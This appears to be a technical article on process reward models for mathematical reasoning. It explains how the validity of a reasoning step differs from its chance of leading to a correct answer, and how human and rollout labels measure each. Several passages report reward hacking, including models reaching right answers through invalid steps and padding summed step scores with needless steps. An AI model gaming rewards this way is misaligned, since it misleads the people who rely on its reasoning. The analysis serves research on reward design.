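# When a reasoning step's validity and its chance of leading to a correct answer come apart

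## Two ways to judge a reasoning step

A large language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning before it states an answer. Researchers score each step of that reasoning to choose among candidate solutions, to steer a search while the model is still writing, or to reward the model during training. Two standards for a good step are common. One is that the step is correct given what came before it, and the other is that a model continuing from it will probably reach the right answer.

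A step's validity and its chance of leading to a correct answer usually go together, because mistakes tend to produce wrong answers. But an unjustified shortcut sometimes makes the right answer more likely, and a valid step sometimes leads to a calculation that the model gets wrong.

### Steps and their validity

A *step* is one unit of written reasoning. Where a step ends is a matter of convention. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) list sentences and double line breaks among the usual boundaries. A *prefix* is the problem plus the steps so far, and a *trace* is the whole written solution. The *policy* is the model that writes the steps, viewed as a rule that gives each possible next step a probability. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. In *Rewarding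 Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe the prefix as the state and the next step as the action. The action only appends the step to the prefix, so the only randomness is in which step the policy writes.

*Validity* depends on how a step relates to the text before it. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. "7 × 8 = 54" is an error because it is false, but an unsupported step is also an error, even if the final answer is still correct. Lee and Hockenmaier find a similar range of definitions in the literature. In commonsense reasoning, a valid step is often one that the earlier steps entail, or at least do not contradict, while in mathematics validity more often means correctness, such as accurate calculation.

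Things get awkward after the first error, since a later step may follow impeccably from a false line. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, call correctness potentially ambiguous from that point on and train their model only to locate the first mistake. Jia and colleagues attach the label to the prefix instead of the step, so that every extension of an erroneous prefix is erroneous too. (Their basic definition covers traces without self-correction, with an extension for traces that backtrack.) Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, let a trace go wrong and come back. In their scheme a prefix is either valid or contains an unresolved error, and each new step $t$ has a probability $\alpha_t$ of breaking a valid state and a probability $\beta_t$ of repairing an invalid one. If $p_t$ is the probability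 that the prefix is valid after step $t$, then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t .$$

If $\beta_t = 0$ for all $t$, this reduces to the rule that an error is permanent. All of these conventions agree up to the first mistake.

### Success probability and advantage

The *success probability* of a prefix is the chance that a named model, continuing from it, reaches the correct final answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and called the model that writes the continuations the *completer*. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, put the same idea as a formula, for a problem $x$ and steps $s_1,\dots,s_t$:

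$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t).$$

In reinforcement learning, the probability that a model will reach a correct answer from a partial solution is called the *value* of that prefix. Value normally means expected total future reward. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) explain in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* that this equals the probability of a correct answer here because the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, without discounting. The definition doesn't consider whether the steps are true, but it does depend on the model completing the solution, so the same text can have a different success probability with a different model.

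A high success probability after a step does not mean that the step did any good, since the prefix may have been promising already. The *advantage* of a step, which Setlur and colleagues also call progress, corrects for this. Write $V(s)$ for the success probability at prefix $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ for the success probability after adding step $a$. If one model both chooses the steps and completes them, with $\pi(a \mid s)$ as its probability of writing $a$, then

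$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a), \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

A step *raises the chance* of a correct answer when $A(s,a)$ is positive for the named completer. This compares the step with the average of what that model would have written next, which is a much easier standard to meet than the best step it could have written.

Setlur and colleagues illustrate the difference between value and advantage with beam search, which keeps only the few most promising prefixes at each stage. In their example, one candidate step lowers a strong prefix's success probability by 0.05, and another raises a weaker prefix's by 0.20. A search that ranks candidates by success probability keeps the first step and discards the weaker prefix, even though the second step improved its chances.

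*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures a step by how much it increases the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This measure is related to advantage but takes less compute. The log-probability reflects how likely the model is to give the correct answer immediately, which is not quite the same as its chance of reaching it after more reasoning.

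### The triangle and its four next steps

The medians of a triangle ABC, the lines from each corner to the midpoint of the opposite side, meet at a point G. What fraction of ABC's area does triangle GBC cover? The answer is 1/3.

Suppose the model will start with one of four steps. The rates in the table are made up for illustration.

| Next step | Chance that the model writes it | Success probability after it | Advantage |
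|---|---|---|---|
| Assume, without justification, that the triangle is equilateral | 0.2 | 0.90 | +0.503 |
| Use the lemma that the medians cut the triangle into six parts of equal area | 0.2 | 0.70 | +0.303 |
| Expand everything in general coordinates | 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.247 |
| Make a sign error | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.377 |

The value before the step is the weighted average of the success rates:

$$0.2(0.90) + 0.2(0.70) + 0.5(0.15) + 0.1(0.02) = 0.397.$$

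Subtracting 0.397 from each success rate gives the advantages. With validity as the other axis, the four steps fill a two-by-two table:

| | Helpful (positive advantage) | Harmful (negative advantage) |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Lemma, +0.303 | General coordinates, −0.247 |
| **Invalid** | Equilateral assumption, +0.503 | Sign error, −0.377 |

For the lemma and the sign error, validity and the chance of a correct answer agree, as expected. The coordinate expansion is correct and would lead to 1/3 if the algebra were done carefully, but this model fails at the algebra 85% of the time. The equilateral assumption has no support in the problem, yet it helps more than any other step here because the symmetry makes the answer easy to see. Advantages also add up along a trace, so a trace that ends correctly gains a total of 0.603, from 0.397 to 1. If it opens with the equilateral assumption, that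 invalid step accounts for more than four fifths of the gain.

In this example, the invalid step also has a higher success rate than the best valid alternative, 0.90 against 0.70. This is a stronger claim than that the step has a positive advantage. If the success rate after the equilateral assumption were 0.50, the value before the step would fall to 0.317, and the assumption would still have an advantage of +0.183, but the model would do better to use the lemma. So even when an invalid step raises the chance of a correct answer, a valid step may raise it more.

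Whether a step is helpful or harmful depends on the completer, but whether it is valid does not. Suppose a second model chooses among the four steps with the same probabilities but handles algebra well, so that its success rate after the coordinate expansion is 0.95. The value before the step is then 0.797, which makes the coordinate expansion helpful (+0.153). The lemma becomes harmful (−0.097), although it is still valid and its success rate is still 0.70. If a completer can recover from any step, all four advantages are zero, and no step is helpful or harmful. Setlur and colleagues note more generally that when a very capable model can succeed from nearly any prefix, its success rates barely distinguish good steps from bad ones.

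The rows are not entirely fixed either. An affine map (a linear map plus a shift) can turn an equilateral triangle into any other triangle, and it preserves midpoints and ratios of areas. The fraction is therefore the same for every triangle, and a writer who says so may assume an equilateral one without loss of generality. Adding that sentence makes the step valid but may barely change the success rate. Validity thus depends on what the writer states, though a judge who knows the affine argument may accept the assumption without it when a stricter judge would not. The explanation matters because the same assumption would give a wrong answer to most questions about the triangle's angles.

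Real labelling schemes contain categories that resemble these cells. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) let human labellers mark a step as neutral, for instance when it was a poor suggestion but technically valid. That label would suit the coordinate expansion. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a language model to sort the steps of traces with correct answers into five kinds: useful, mechanical, redundant, needlessly backtracking, and erroneous. Its erroneous steps are locally invalid even though the final answer is right. Its redundant steps restate something already established, so they are likely to have an advantage near zero and fall on the line between the columns. The language model assigns these labels by reading the trace, not by measuring success rates, so an "erroneous" step may have helped, had no effect, or done harm that later steps corrected.

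### Two kinds of reward model

A reward model is trained to score another model's output. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns only from whether complete solutions end in the correct answer. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on human judgements of steps, while Wang and colleagues trained theirs on labels computed from *rollouts*, which are sampled continuations from a prefix to a final answer. Both kinds of model are called PRMs. Gadetsky and colleagues note this in a footnote, and Lee and Hockenmaier complain that it is often unclear which kind a paper is about, and that as a result it has become common to train on one kind of label and test on the other.

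In the triangle example, a perfect PRM for validity would give the equilateral assumption 0 and the coordinate expansion 1. A perfect PRM for success probability would give them 0.90 and 0.15, ranking the invalid step higher.

An ORM can in fact be closer to the second of these models than a PRM for validity is. Yu and colleagues consider a model that receives the final result of a solution, 1 or 0, as its training target at every step. They show that the score with the lowest squared error for a prefix is

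$$f(\text{prefix}) = \frac{\text{training solutions through this prefix that end correctly}}{\text{all training solutions through this prefix}},$$

which is an estimate of success probability. No one has labelled a step, and the model still learns to forecast from partial solutions.

### Label noise or the right target

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a step when its validity and its probability of success conflict. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) hold in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a step's correctness is intrinsic to the reasoning and should not vary with the policy. They therefore treat a high rollout score for an incorrect step as a false positive, and a low score for a correct step as a false negative. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, likewise reserve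 the term "process reward model" for models that evaluate the current step, and use "value model" for those that forecast later success.

Xie and colleagues attribute their false positives to self-correction, and they remove rollouts in which a later step explicitly revises the earlier one. This filter would miss the equilateral assumption, which no later step needs to correct because it still leads to the right answer for this question. Jia and colleagues share the objection to rollout scores, but they train on final answers under the principle that a chain is correct only if every step is. A trace that assumes an equilateral triangle and answers 1/3 would therefore enter their training data labeled error-free. Gan and colleagues reduce this problem by taking their outcome labels from a dataset that a language-model judge had already filtered.

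Setlur and colleagues, by contrast, argue that step rewards exist to increase the number of correct final answers, and that a policy may have to write repetitive "and even incorrect steps" to find those answers. Yu and colleagues argue more narrowly that when a search has to choose which partial solution to extend, a solution's potential matters more than the correctness of its steps so far. Wang and colleagues use success probability but concede that it adds some noise.

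The word "noise" has two meanings in this argument. Li and colleagues use it for the sampling error in an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. With 16 rollouts, the usual number in their training data, the estimate for a prefix with a true success rate of 0.90 has a standard deviation of 0.075, and 1,600 rollouts would reduce that to 0.0075. Xie and colleagues use it for the gap between success probability and validity. Extra rollouts do not close that gap, and only establish more precisely that the equilateral assumption leads to the right answer 90% of the time.

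Whether that gap is an error depends largely on what the score is for. Someone who wants only the fraction and won't read the working has little reason to penalize the assumption. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) considers people who debug a model or learn from its solutions, and agents that act on intermediate results. For them, one wrong step can do harm even when the answer is right. Lee and Hockenmaier treat validity and contribution to the answer as separate criteria, neither of which implies the other. The two also conflict outside contrived examples. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a 2024 benchmark in which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

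## How people and rollouts label a step

Human labels for "correctness" usually cover more than validity, because researchers often also ask annotators whether the step helps solve the problem. Rollout labels instead measure whether continuations from a step reach the correct answer, and researchers then treat the result as a judgement of the step's correctness.

### The first major mistake

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, collected step labels on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each annotator saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if the information in it was incorrect, or if reaching the correct solution would require undoing it. The researchers labelled every step before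 the mistake correct, and that step and everything after it incorrect. This gave them 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

The first condition is about validity. The second is about prospects, but it requires only that some route to the correct solution remains, however rarely a particular model would find it. The coordinate expansion in the triangle example meets the second condition, since a careful writer could finish the algebra. A step that commits the solution to a hopeless plan fails it, even if every statement in the step is true.

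The two conditions can disagree on real traces. In one of the GSM8K problems, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet that Julia rows, and she has 80 feet to go. A model wrote that the boat took on 2/10 = 0.2 litres for every ten feet. That figure is correct per foot and wrong per ten feet, and the annotator marked the step as the first mistake. But a solver could multiply 0.2 by 80 and get the right answer, 16, without undoing anything. (The model botched this multiplication as well, wrote 1.6 litres, and then gave 16 as its final answer anyway.)

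### Positive, neutral and negative

PRM800K, a dataset from Lightman and colleagues, contains about 800,000 step labels on competition problems, each positive, neutral or negative. Their detailed instructions define a neutral step as appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step meets those criteria and also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative.

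Positive and neutral steps are both correct, so validity doesn't distinguish them. In the released data, for example, one solution opens by restating that it wants the largest integer dividing both 20! and 200,000. The labeller rated this neutral because it is true but makes no progress. A correct step can also be rated negative if it is unreasonable or too hard to check. Labellers were also instructed to reject steps that led to an immediately obvious dead end, but they could give the top rating to a sensible attempt that later turned out to be the wrong direction. They were therefore judging how promising a step looks to a thoughtful reader, which may differ a lot from how often a given model succeeds after it.

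The paper's main text defines the labels less strictly than the detailed instructions, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as the valid but poor suggestions mentioned earlier. Under the detailed instructions, some of those would be negative, because a poor suggestion may not be reasonable. A labeller could give the coordinate expansion any of the three labels: positive if they see it as progress, neutral if they see it as a valid but poor idea, and negative if it packs in more algebra than a reader can easily verify.

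A two-way label has to count neutral steps as either positive or negative. Counting them as positive brings the label closer to validity, but a restatement of the problem then gets the same label as the lemma about the medians. If they count as negative, a step must make progress to be positive, so a true remark that doesn't advance the solution gets the same label as a sign error.

Lightman and colleagues tried both in a best-of-N test, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N sampled solutions. With 1,860 solutions per problem, they computed a solution's score either as the product of its step scores or as the lowest of them:

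| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

These are the shares of 500 test problems on which the chosen solution had the correct answer, so the largest gap is four problems, and the choice barely mattered here. But the reward model had learned all three labels in every case, and only the way of combining its predictions changed. The test also grades final answers, so it is weak evidence of how well the scores identify invalid steps. Lightman and colleagues chose to count neutral as positive. The choice may matter more in training, where a policy could earn high scores for steps that make no progress, and labellers had already seen solutions stall this way.

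### Errors without a progress test

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, came closest to asking about validity alone. Their benchmark has 3,400 model-written solutions, including the Omni-MATH ones behind the 51.8% figure above, and annotators marked the earliest error in each. The instructions describe four kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula;
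- logical errors, including invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions;
- conceptual errors, where the solution misunderstands a concept or the problem;
- missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity.

The list isn't exhaustive, and Zheng and colleagues encouraged annotators to rely on their own expertise. Still, none of the four kinds covers a valid step that makes no progress. When Zheng and colleagues trained their own PRM on PRM800K, they counted the dataset's neutral steps as positive, which fits this view of correctness.

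The researchers also had to decide what counted as a step, because some models put a blank line after every short remark while others wrote long paragraphs containing several inferences. Before annotation, they had a language model divide each solution again into logically complete steps.

Applied to the triangle, the three rubrics would probably give these labels:

| Rubric | Annotators also saw | Equilateral assumption | Coordinate expansion |
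|---|---|---|---|
| First major mistake | Reference solution | Incorrect, if an unsupported assumption counts as incorrect information | Correct |
| PRM800K | Final answer only | Negative | Positive, neutral or negative |
| ProcessBench | Reference solution and answer | Error (unwarranted assumption) | Correct |

Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one path. Zheng and colleagues provided reference solutions because even annotators with doctoral-level mathematics hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach. The annotators in both studies knew the answer, which may make it easier to accept a doubtful step that leads to it.

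### Checks on annotators

All three groups screened their annotators. Uesato and colleagues admitted 21 of 91 candidates, requiring each to find the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions. They later dropped the training labels of four people who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. Lightman and colleagues required 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels on 30 screening questions, and later mixed check questions into the work. Zheng and colleagues gave candidates an exam, then had three experts label each solution, adding up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly for lack of agreement, so the benchmark probably leaves out many borderline cases.

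Annotators find it harder to agree when the final answer is right. On doubly labelled training solutions, the annotators whom Uesato and colleagues kept agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. (This is slightly flattering, since the researchers had used the same solutions to decide whom to keep.) On evaluation solutions, all with correct final answers, two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole trace was correct. That sounds similar, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, fell from 0.915 to 0.34. Kappa is

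$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}},$$

so 87% agreement with a kappa of 0.34 implies that chance alone would have produced about 80%. Most of these traces looked fine to everyone, and annotators often disagreed about the rest. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer usually comes with a fairly clear-cut mistake, whereas errors in a trace with the right answer can be subtler.

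PRM800K has few invalid steps that are followed by the right answer, because Lightman and colleagues chose mainly solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current reward model scored highly. They reasoned that such a solution must contain a step the model had scored wrongly. Choosing solutions this way is an efficient way to find mistakes, but only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end correctly.

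### Labels from rollouts

Rollouts replace the annotator with a model and an answer key. The procedure in *Math-Shepherd*, by Wang and colleagues, is:

1. Take a problem with a known answer $a^*$ and a model's solution, split into steps.
2. For each step $t$, give the completer the problem and the steps up to and including $t$.
3. Sample $K$ continuations, each running to a final answer $a_1, \dots, a_K$.
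4. Compare these answers with $a^*$ and turn the result into a label for step $t$.

Wang and colleagues used two formulas for the last part. The *soft label* is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, and the *hard label* is 1 if any of them does:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*), \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\, \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*).$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both formulas are still common, and Xie and colleagues give them in their 2026 paper.

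Wang and colleagues labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions by sampling eight rollouts per step from a completer with 7 billion parameters. They trained their PRM on hard labels for convenience, with two output tokens for "has potential" and "no potential". These names are more accurate than "correct" and "incorrect", which later papers often use for the same labels.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* that, false positives aside, a prefix in logical reasoning should count as correct if any rollout from it reaches the correct answer. This supports reading a hard label as a validity label, but false positives are a large exception. A false statement can imply a true one, so even flawless reasoning from an invalid step may reach the right answer, and a completer can also spot the error and repair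 it.

Soft labels keep more information than hard labels, but they still measure the chance of success rather than validity. *MM-PRM* (2025), which trains a PRM for problems with images, uses them because a sound step in a visually difficult problem may have a low success rate, and a hard cutoff could mark it as bad. But the soft label for that step is also low, so the PRM still learns to give it a low score. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) treats soft labels near 0.5 as uncertain, although with enough rollouts 0.5 can be a precise estimate of the success rate.

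*GenPRM* (2025) observes that many steps with at least one successful rollout are incorrect. It aims to label a step positive only if the step is both correct and beneficial, so it divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it and compares the ratio with a threshold. In the triangle example, the ratio is 0.38 for the coordinate expansion, 1.76 for the lemma and 2.27 for the equilateral assumption. The ratio measures benefit but not correctness, and the equilateral assumption has the highest ratio even though it is invalid.

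### How often a hard label is 1

Suppose that the completer succeeds from a prefix with probability $p$. Each rollout fails with probability $1-p$. The rollouts are independent samples from the same prefix, so all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, and

$$\Pr(y^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^K.$$

If the completer recovers from an invalid step 10% of the time, eight rollouts will give that step a hard label of 1, marking it correct, with probability $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$. If the completer succeeds only 2% of the time after a valid step in a hard problem, eight rollouts will give that step a hard label of 0, marking it as an error, with probability $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$.

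More rollouts help the valid step and make things worse for the invalid one:

| Chance of a hard label of 1 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid step, 10% success | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Valid step, 2% success | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |

No choice of $K$ makes the valid step more likely than the invalid one to get a 1, because the completer succeeds more often after the invalid step. Soft labels have the same problem, since for any $K$ they average 0.10 for the invalid step and 0.02 for the valid one.

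Another way to see what a hard label measures is to ask when it is as likely to be 1 as 0. Setting the formula to one half gives

$$p = 1 - 2^{-1/K},$$

which is 8.3% for eight rollouts and 1.1% for 64. A hard label is thus a blurry test of whether the success probability is above a cutoff, and the cutoff falls as the number of rollouts grows. With enough rollouts, every step from which success is possible at all gets a 1. Wang and colleagues saw something like this on a small set of hand-checked GSM8K steps, where hard labels became less accurate beyond four rollouts, and they suspected false positives.

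With $K = 8$, the equilateral assumption and the lemma would almost certainly both get a hard label of 1. The coordinate expansion would get a 1 about 73% of the time and the sign error about 15%. Because the cutoff is low, the hard label usually matches the coordinate expansion's validity despite that step's low success rate, but the invalid equilateral assumption still gets a 1.

The 57% applies to a step whose own recovery rate is 10%. It would be too high for a group of invalid steps whose recovery rates vary but average 10%, because the formula flattens out as $p$ rises. For example, if the completer never recovers from half of the steps and recovers from the other half 20% of the time, only about 42% of the group get a hard label of 1.

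### Finding the first error by binary search

Labelling every step this way takes a lot of computation, because a solution with $M$ steps needs $K \times M$ rollouts, each of which may generate most of a solution. Luo and colleagues use fewer rollouts by searching only for the first error in a solution that goes wrong. They run rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, they take the first half to be correct and search the second half. If none does, they search the first half. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left. The number of rollouts then grows with $K \log M$ instead of $K \times M$.

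In Luo and colleagues' worked example, the search tests the solution after step 4, then step 6, then step 7. A quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half after step 6, and none after step 7, so the search places the first error at step 7. Luo and colleagues keep the rollouts in a tree so that later searches can start from them, and they favour wrong rollouts that branch from prefixes with high success rates. They collected more than 1.5 million step labels in this way.

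The method assumes, as Luo and colleagues state, that there are no false positives or negatives. Binary search depends on this more than step-by-step labelling does, because one misleading test sends it to the wrong half. Suppose that an eight-step solution has its first error at step 3, and that the completer succeeds 50% of the time from any prefix before the error and 10% of the time from any prefix after it. With eight rollouts per test, the search first tests step 4. There is a 57% chance that some rollout succeeds, in which case the search moves on to steps 5 to 8 and treats the real error as correct. To find the error, it needs a failure at step 4, a success at step 2 and a failure at step 3:

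$$0.43 \times 0.996 \times 0.43 \approx 0.18.$$

Testing the steps in order and stopping at the first one with no successful rollouts would find the error about 43% of the time, which is also poor but more than twice the rate for binary search. When the completer almost never recovers from an error, the two methods give nearly the same result, and binary search tests fewer steps. So binary search works best with completers that cannot repair their mistakes, and a more capable completer may make it less reliable at locating the first invalid step.

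### Why labelling stops at the first error

Most of these schemes stop labelling at the first error or ignore the steps after it. For human labels, this is partly because a later step that follows correctly from a false line is ambiguous, as described earlier. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error for this reason.

Lightman and colleagues had two further reasons for stopping at the first mistake. The first was to compare step labels fairly with outcome labels. Both kinds of label show that every step of a correct solution is right (assuming that no invalid solution reaches the right answer) and that an incorrect solution contains a mistake. Step labels add only the location of the first mistake, and labeling later steps would give the PRM a larger advantage. The second reason was that stopping there adds little work, because when a solution's answer is hard to check, labelers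 already have to look for its first mistake to decide whether it is correct.

Researchers who use rollouts have mostly kept the convention. Zhang and colleagues delete every step after the first one with a hard label of 0. They argue that validity no longer matters after an error and that the extra steps might confuse the model in training. *GenPRM* keeps the later steps but sets their success rates to 0.

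The argument about ambiguity doesn't apply to rollouts, however, because the chance of reaching the correct answer is as well defined after an error as before it. If step 5 corrects a mistake in step 3, rollouts from step 5 may succeed often, and a label computed there would reflect the recovery. Setting that label to 0 replaces a measured success rate with a rule about validity, and deleting it leaves the PRM with no example of a solution that recovers from an error.

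## Which policies each label rewards in theory

Even with unlimited annotation and rollouts, training on validity and training on success probability would lead to different policies. To work out which ones, we need to distinguish the policy in training, $\pi$, from the completer used to measure success, $\mu$, which may be another model. The superscript on $V$, $Q$ or $A$ indicates the completer, so $A^\mu(s,a)$ is the advantage of step $a$ at prefix $s$ when $\mu$ finishes the solution. $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is also known as the *action value* or *Q-value*. The step's validity, $c(s,a)$, is 1 if the step is valid and 0 if it is not. A finished trace has value 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

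### Choosing the opening step

In the triangle example, one model writes the steps and completes them, and it succeeds 39.7% of the time. Suppose that someone deletes the two invalid openings and keeps the valid ones in their original proportions. The success rate becomes

$$\frac{0.2(0.70) + 0.5(0.15)}{0.2 + 0.5} \approx 0.307.$$

The filter leaves only valid openings, and the model then solves the problem less often. It removes the sign error, which almost never led to a correct answer, but it also removes the equilateral assumption, and together these two invalid openings led to a correct answer 60.7% of the time. Removing invalid steps raises the success rate only if valid steps lead to correct answers more often, on average, than invalid ones.

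The lemma and the coordinate expansion are both valid, so any policy that mixes the two gets a perfect validity score, and its success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 70%. A policy that maximises $Q$ always assumes an equilateral triangle, which gives a 90% success rate but is never valid. A policy that maximises $Q$ among the valid steps always chooses the lemma and succeeds 70% of the time.

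Requiring a valid opening therefore lowers this model's chance of reaching the correct answer by 20 percentage points. It would not lower the chance for the second model in the original example, which is better at algebra, because that model's best opening, the coordinate expansion, is already valid and leads to the correct answer 95% of the time.

### Training with a penalty for change

Training rarely goes all the way to the maximum. A common objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a step reward $r(a)$, the new policy $\pi'$ maximises

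$$\sum_a \pi'(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi'(a)\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi'$ from $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi' = \pi^*$. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the same formula for whole traces, and Setlur and colleagues derive an idealised training update of the same form, in which the learning rate takes the place of $1/\beta$.

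The table gives the formula's results for the four openings when $\beta = 0.2$ and the completer stays fixed. The last column uses the product $cQ$, so a step is rewarded with its success probability only if it is valid.

| | Original | Reward $c$ | Reward $Q$ | Reward $cQ$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral assumption | 20% | 0.2% | 69.8% | 2.5% |
| Lemma | 20% | 28.5% | 25.7% | 83.0% |
| General coordinates | 50% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
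| Sign error | 10% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| **Success rate** | 39.7% | 30.8% | 81.4% | 62.4% |
| **Valid openings** | 70% | 99.7% | 29.8% | 96.2% |

As $\beta$ shrinks, the policy trained on validity approaches the filtered one above, because training multiplies the probabilities of both valid steps by the same factor, which preserves their ratio. The model favors the coordinate expansion over the lemma only because it did so before training.

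The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists correct answers reached through incorrect logic as a form of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. In the $Q$ column, the model does this even though the reward measures success perfectly, so a more accurate estimate of $Q$ would not prevent this.

Rewarding $A$ instead of $Q$ would give the same column, because subtracting $V$ from every reward multiplies every weight by $e^{-V/\beta}$, and this factor cancels when the weights are divided by $Z$. The choice between the two rewards matters only when a policy collects them over several steps.

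### Rewards that add up

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the sum of the rewards along the way, which can encourage odd detours. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point.

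Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give guidance without this side effect. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. Without discounting, everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

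All policies start from the same problem $s_0$. If every finished trace also has potential 0, the bonus adds up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the policy does, so adding it doesn't change which policy is best. A policy can't accumulate bonus by repeatedly raising and lowering the potential, because each drop cancels the earlier gain.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without more knowledge of the environment, any bonus for moves that isn't a difference of potentials may change which policy is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

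If shaping doesn't change the goal, it can only help by making learning faster. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different Q-value estimates. Klassen notes that the best achievable value is a particularly good potential because it makes the remaining learning problem easy.

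This guarantee is also a limitation for anyone who wants valid reasoning. If the equilateral assumption was better than the lemma before, a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged cannot make the lemma preferable, so a reward that favours validity for its own sake has to change the objective.

Adding up validity labels changes the objective for the worse, because every extra valid step earns another point. A correct three-step solution earns 3 for its steps and perhaps 1 for its answer, while ten true restatements of the problem earn 10 without answering it. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes how a model can raise its summed PRM score by repeating unnecessary steps. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites reports of models that add many correct but unnecessary steps without giving more correct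 answers.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trace the mechanism through a response from their own training, scored by a PRM they trained on PRM800K's human labels. The response has three steps of preliminary thinking followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Summing the rewards makes the thinking steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the model learns to think without solving anything.

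### Sum, product and minimum

A valid argument needs every step to be valid, which suggests multiplying the labels or taking the lowest. With labels of exactly 0 or 1, the product and the minimum are the same, and both are 1 only if the whole trace is valid. They differ when a PRM gives probabilities, as these invented traces show:

| Validity scores of the steps | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
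| 5 steps: four at 0.99, one at 0.90 | 4.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 100 steps: all at 0.99 | 99 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 100 steps: 99 at 0.99, one at 0.05 | 98.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The sum ranks the long trace with an almost certain error far above the short, probably valid one. The product is the chance that the whole trace is valid, provided that each score is the chance that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) uses the middle row to show how far the sum and the product can diverge, since a process can have an expected score of 99 out of 100 and still contain an error more often than not. The minimum ignores how small risks accumulate and ranks the trace in the middle row first.

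Cheng and colleagues chose the minimum. Up to and including the worst step, every step receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive nothing. They implement this by reweighting the rewards,

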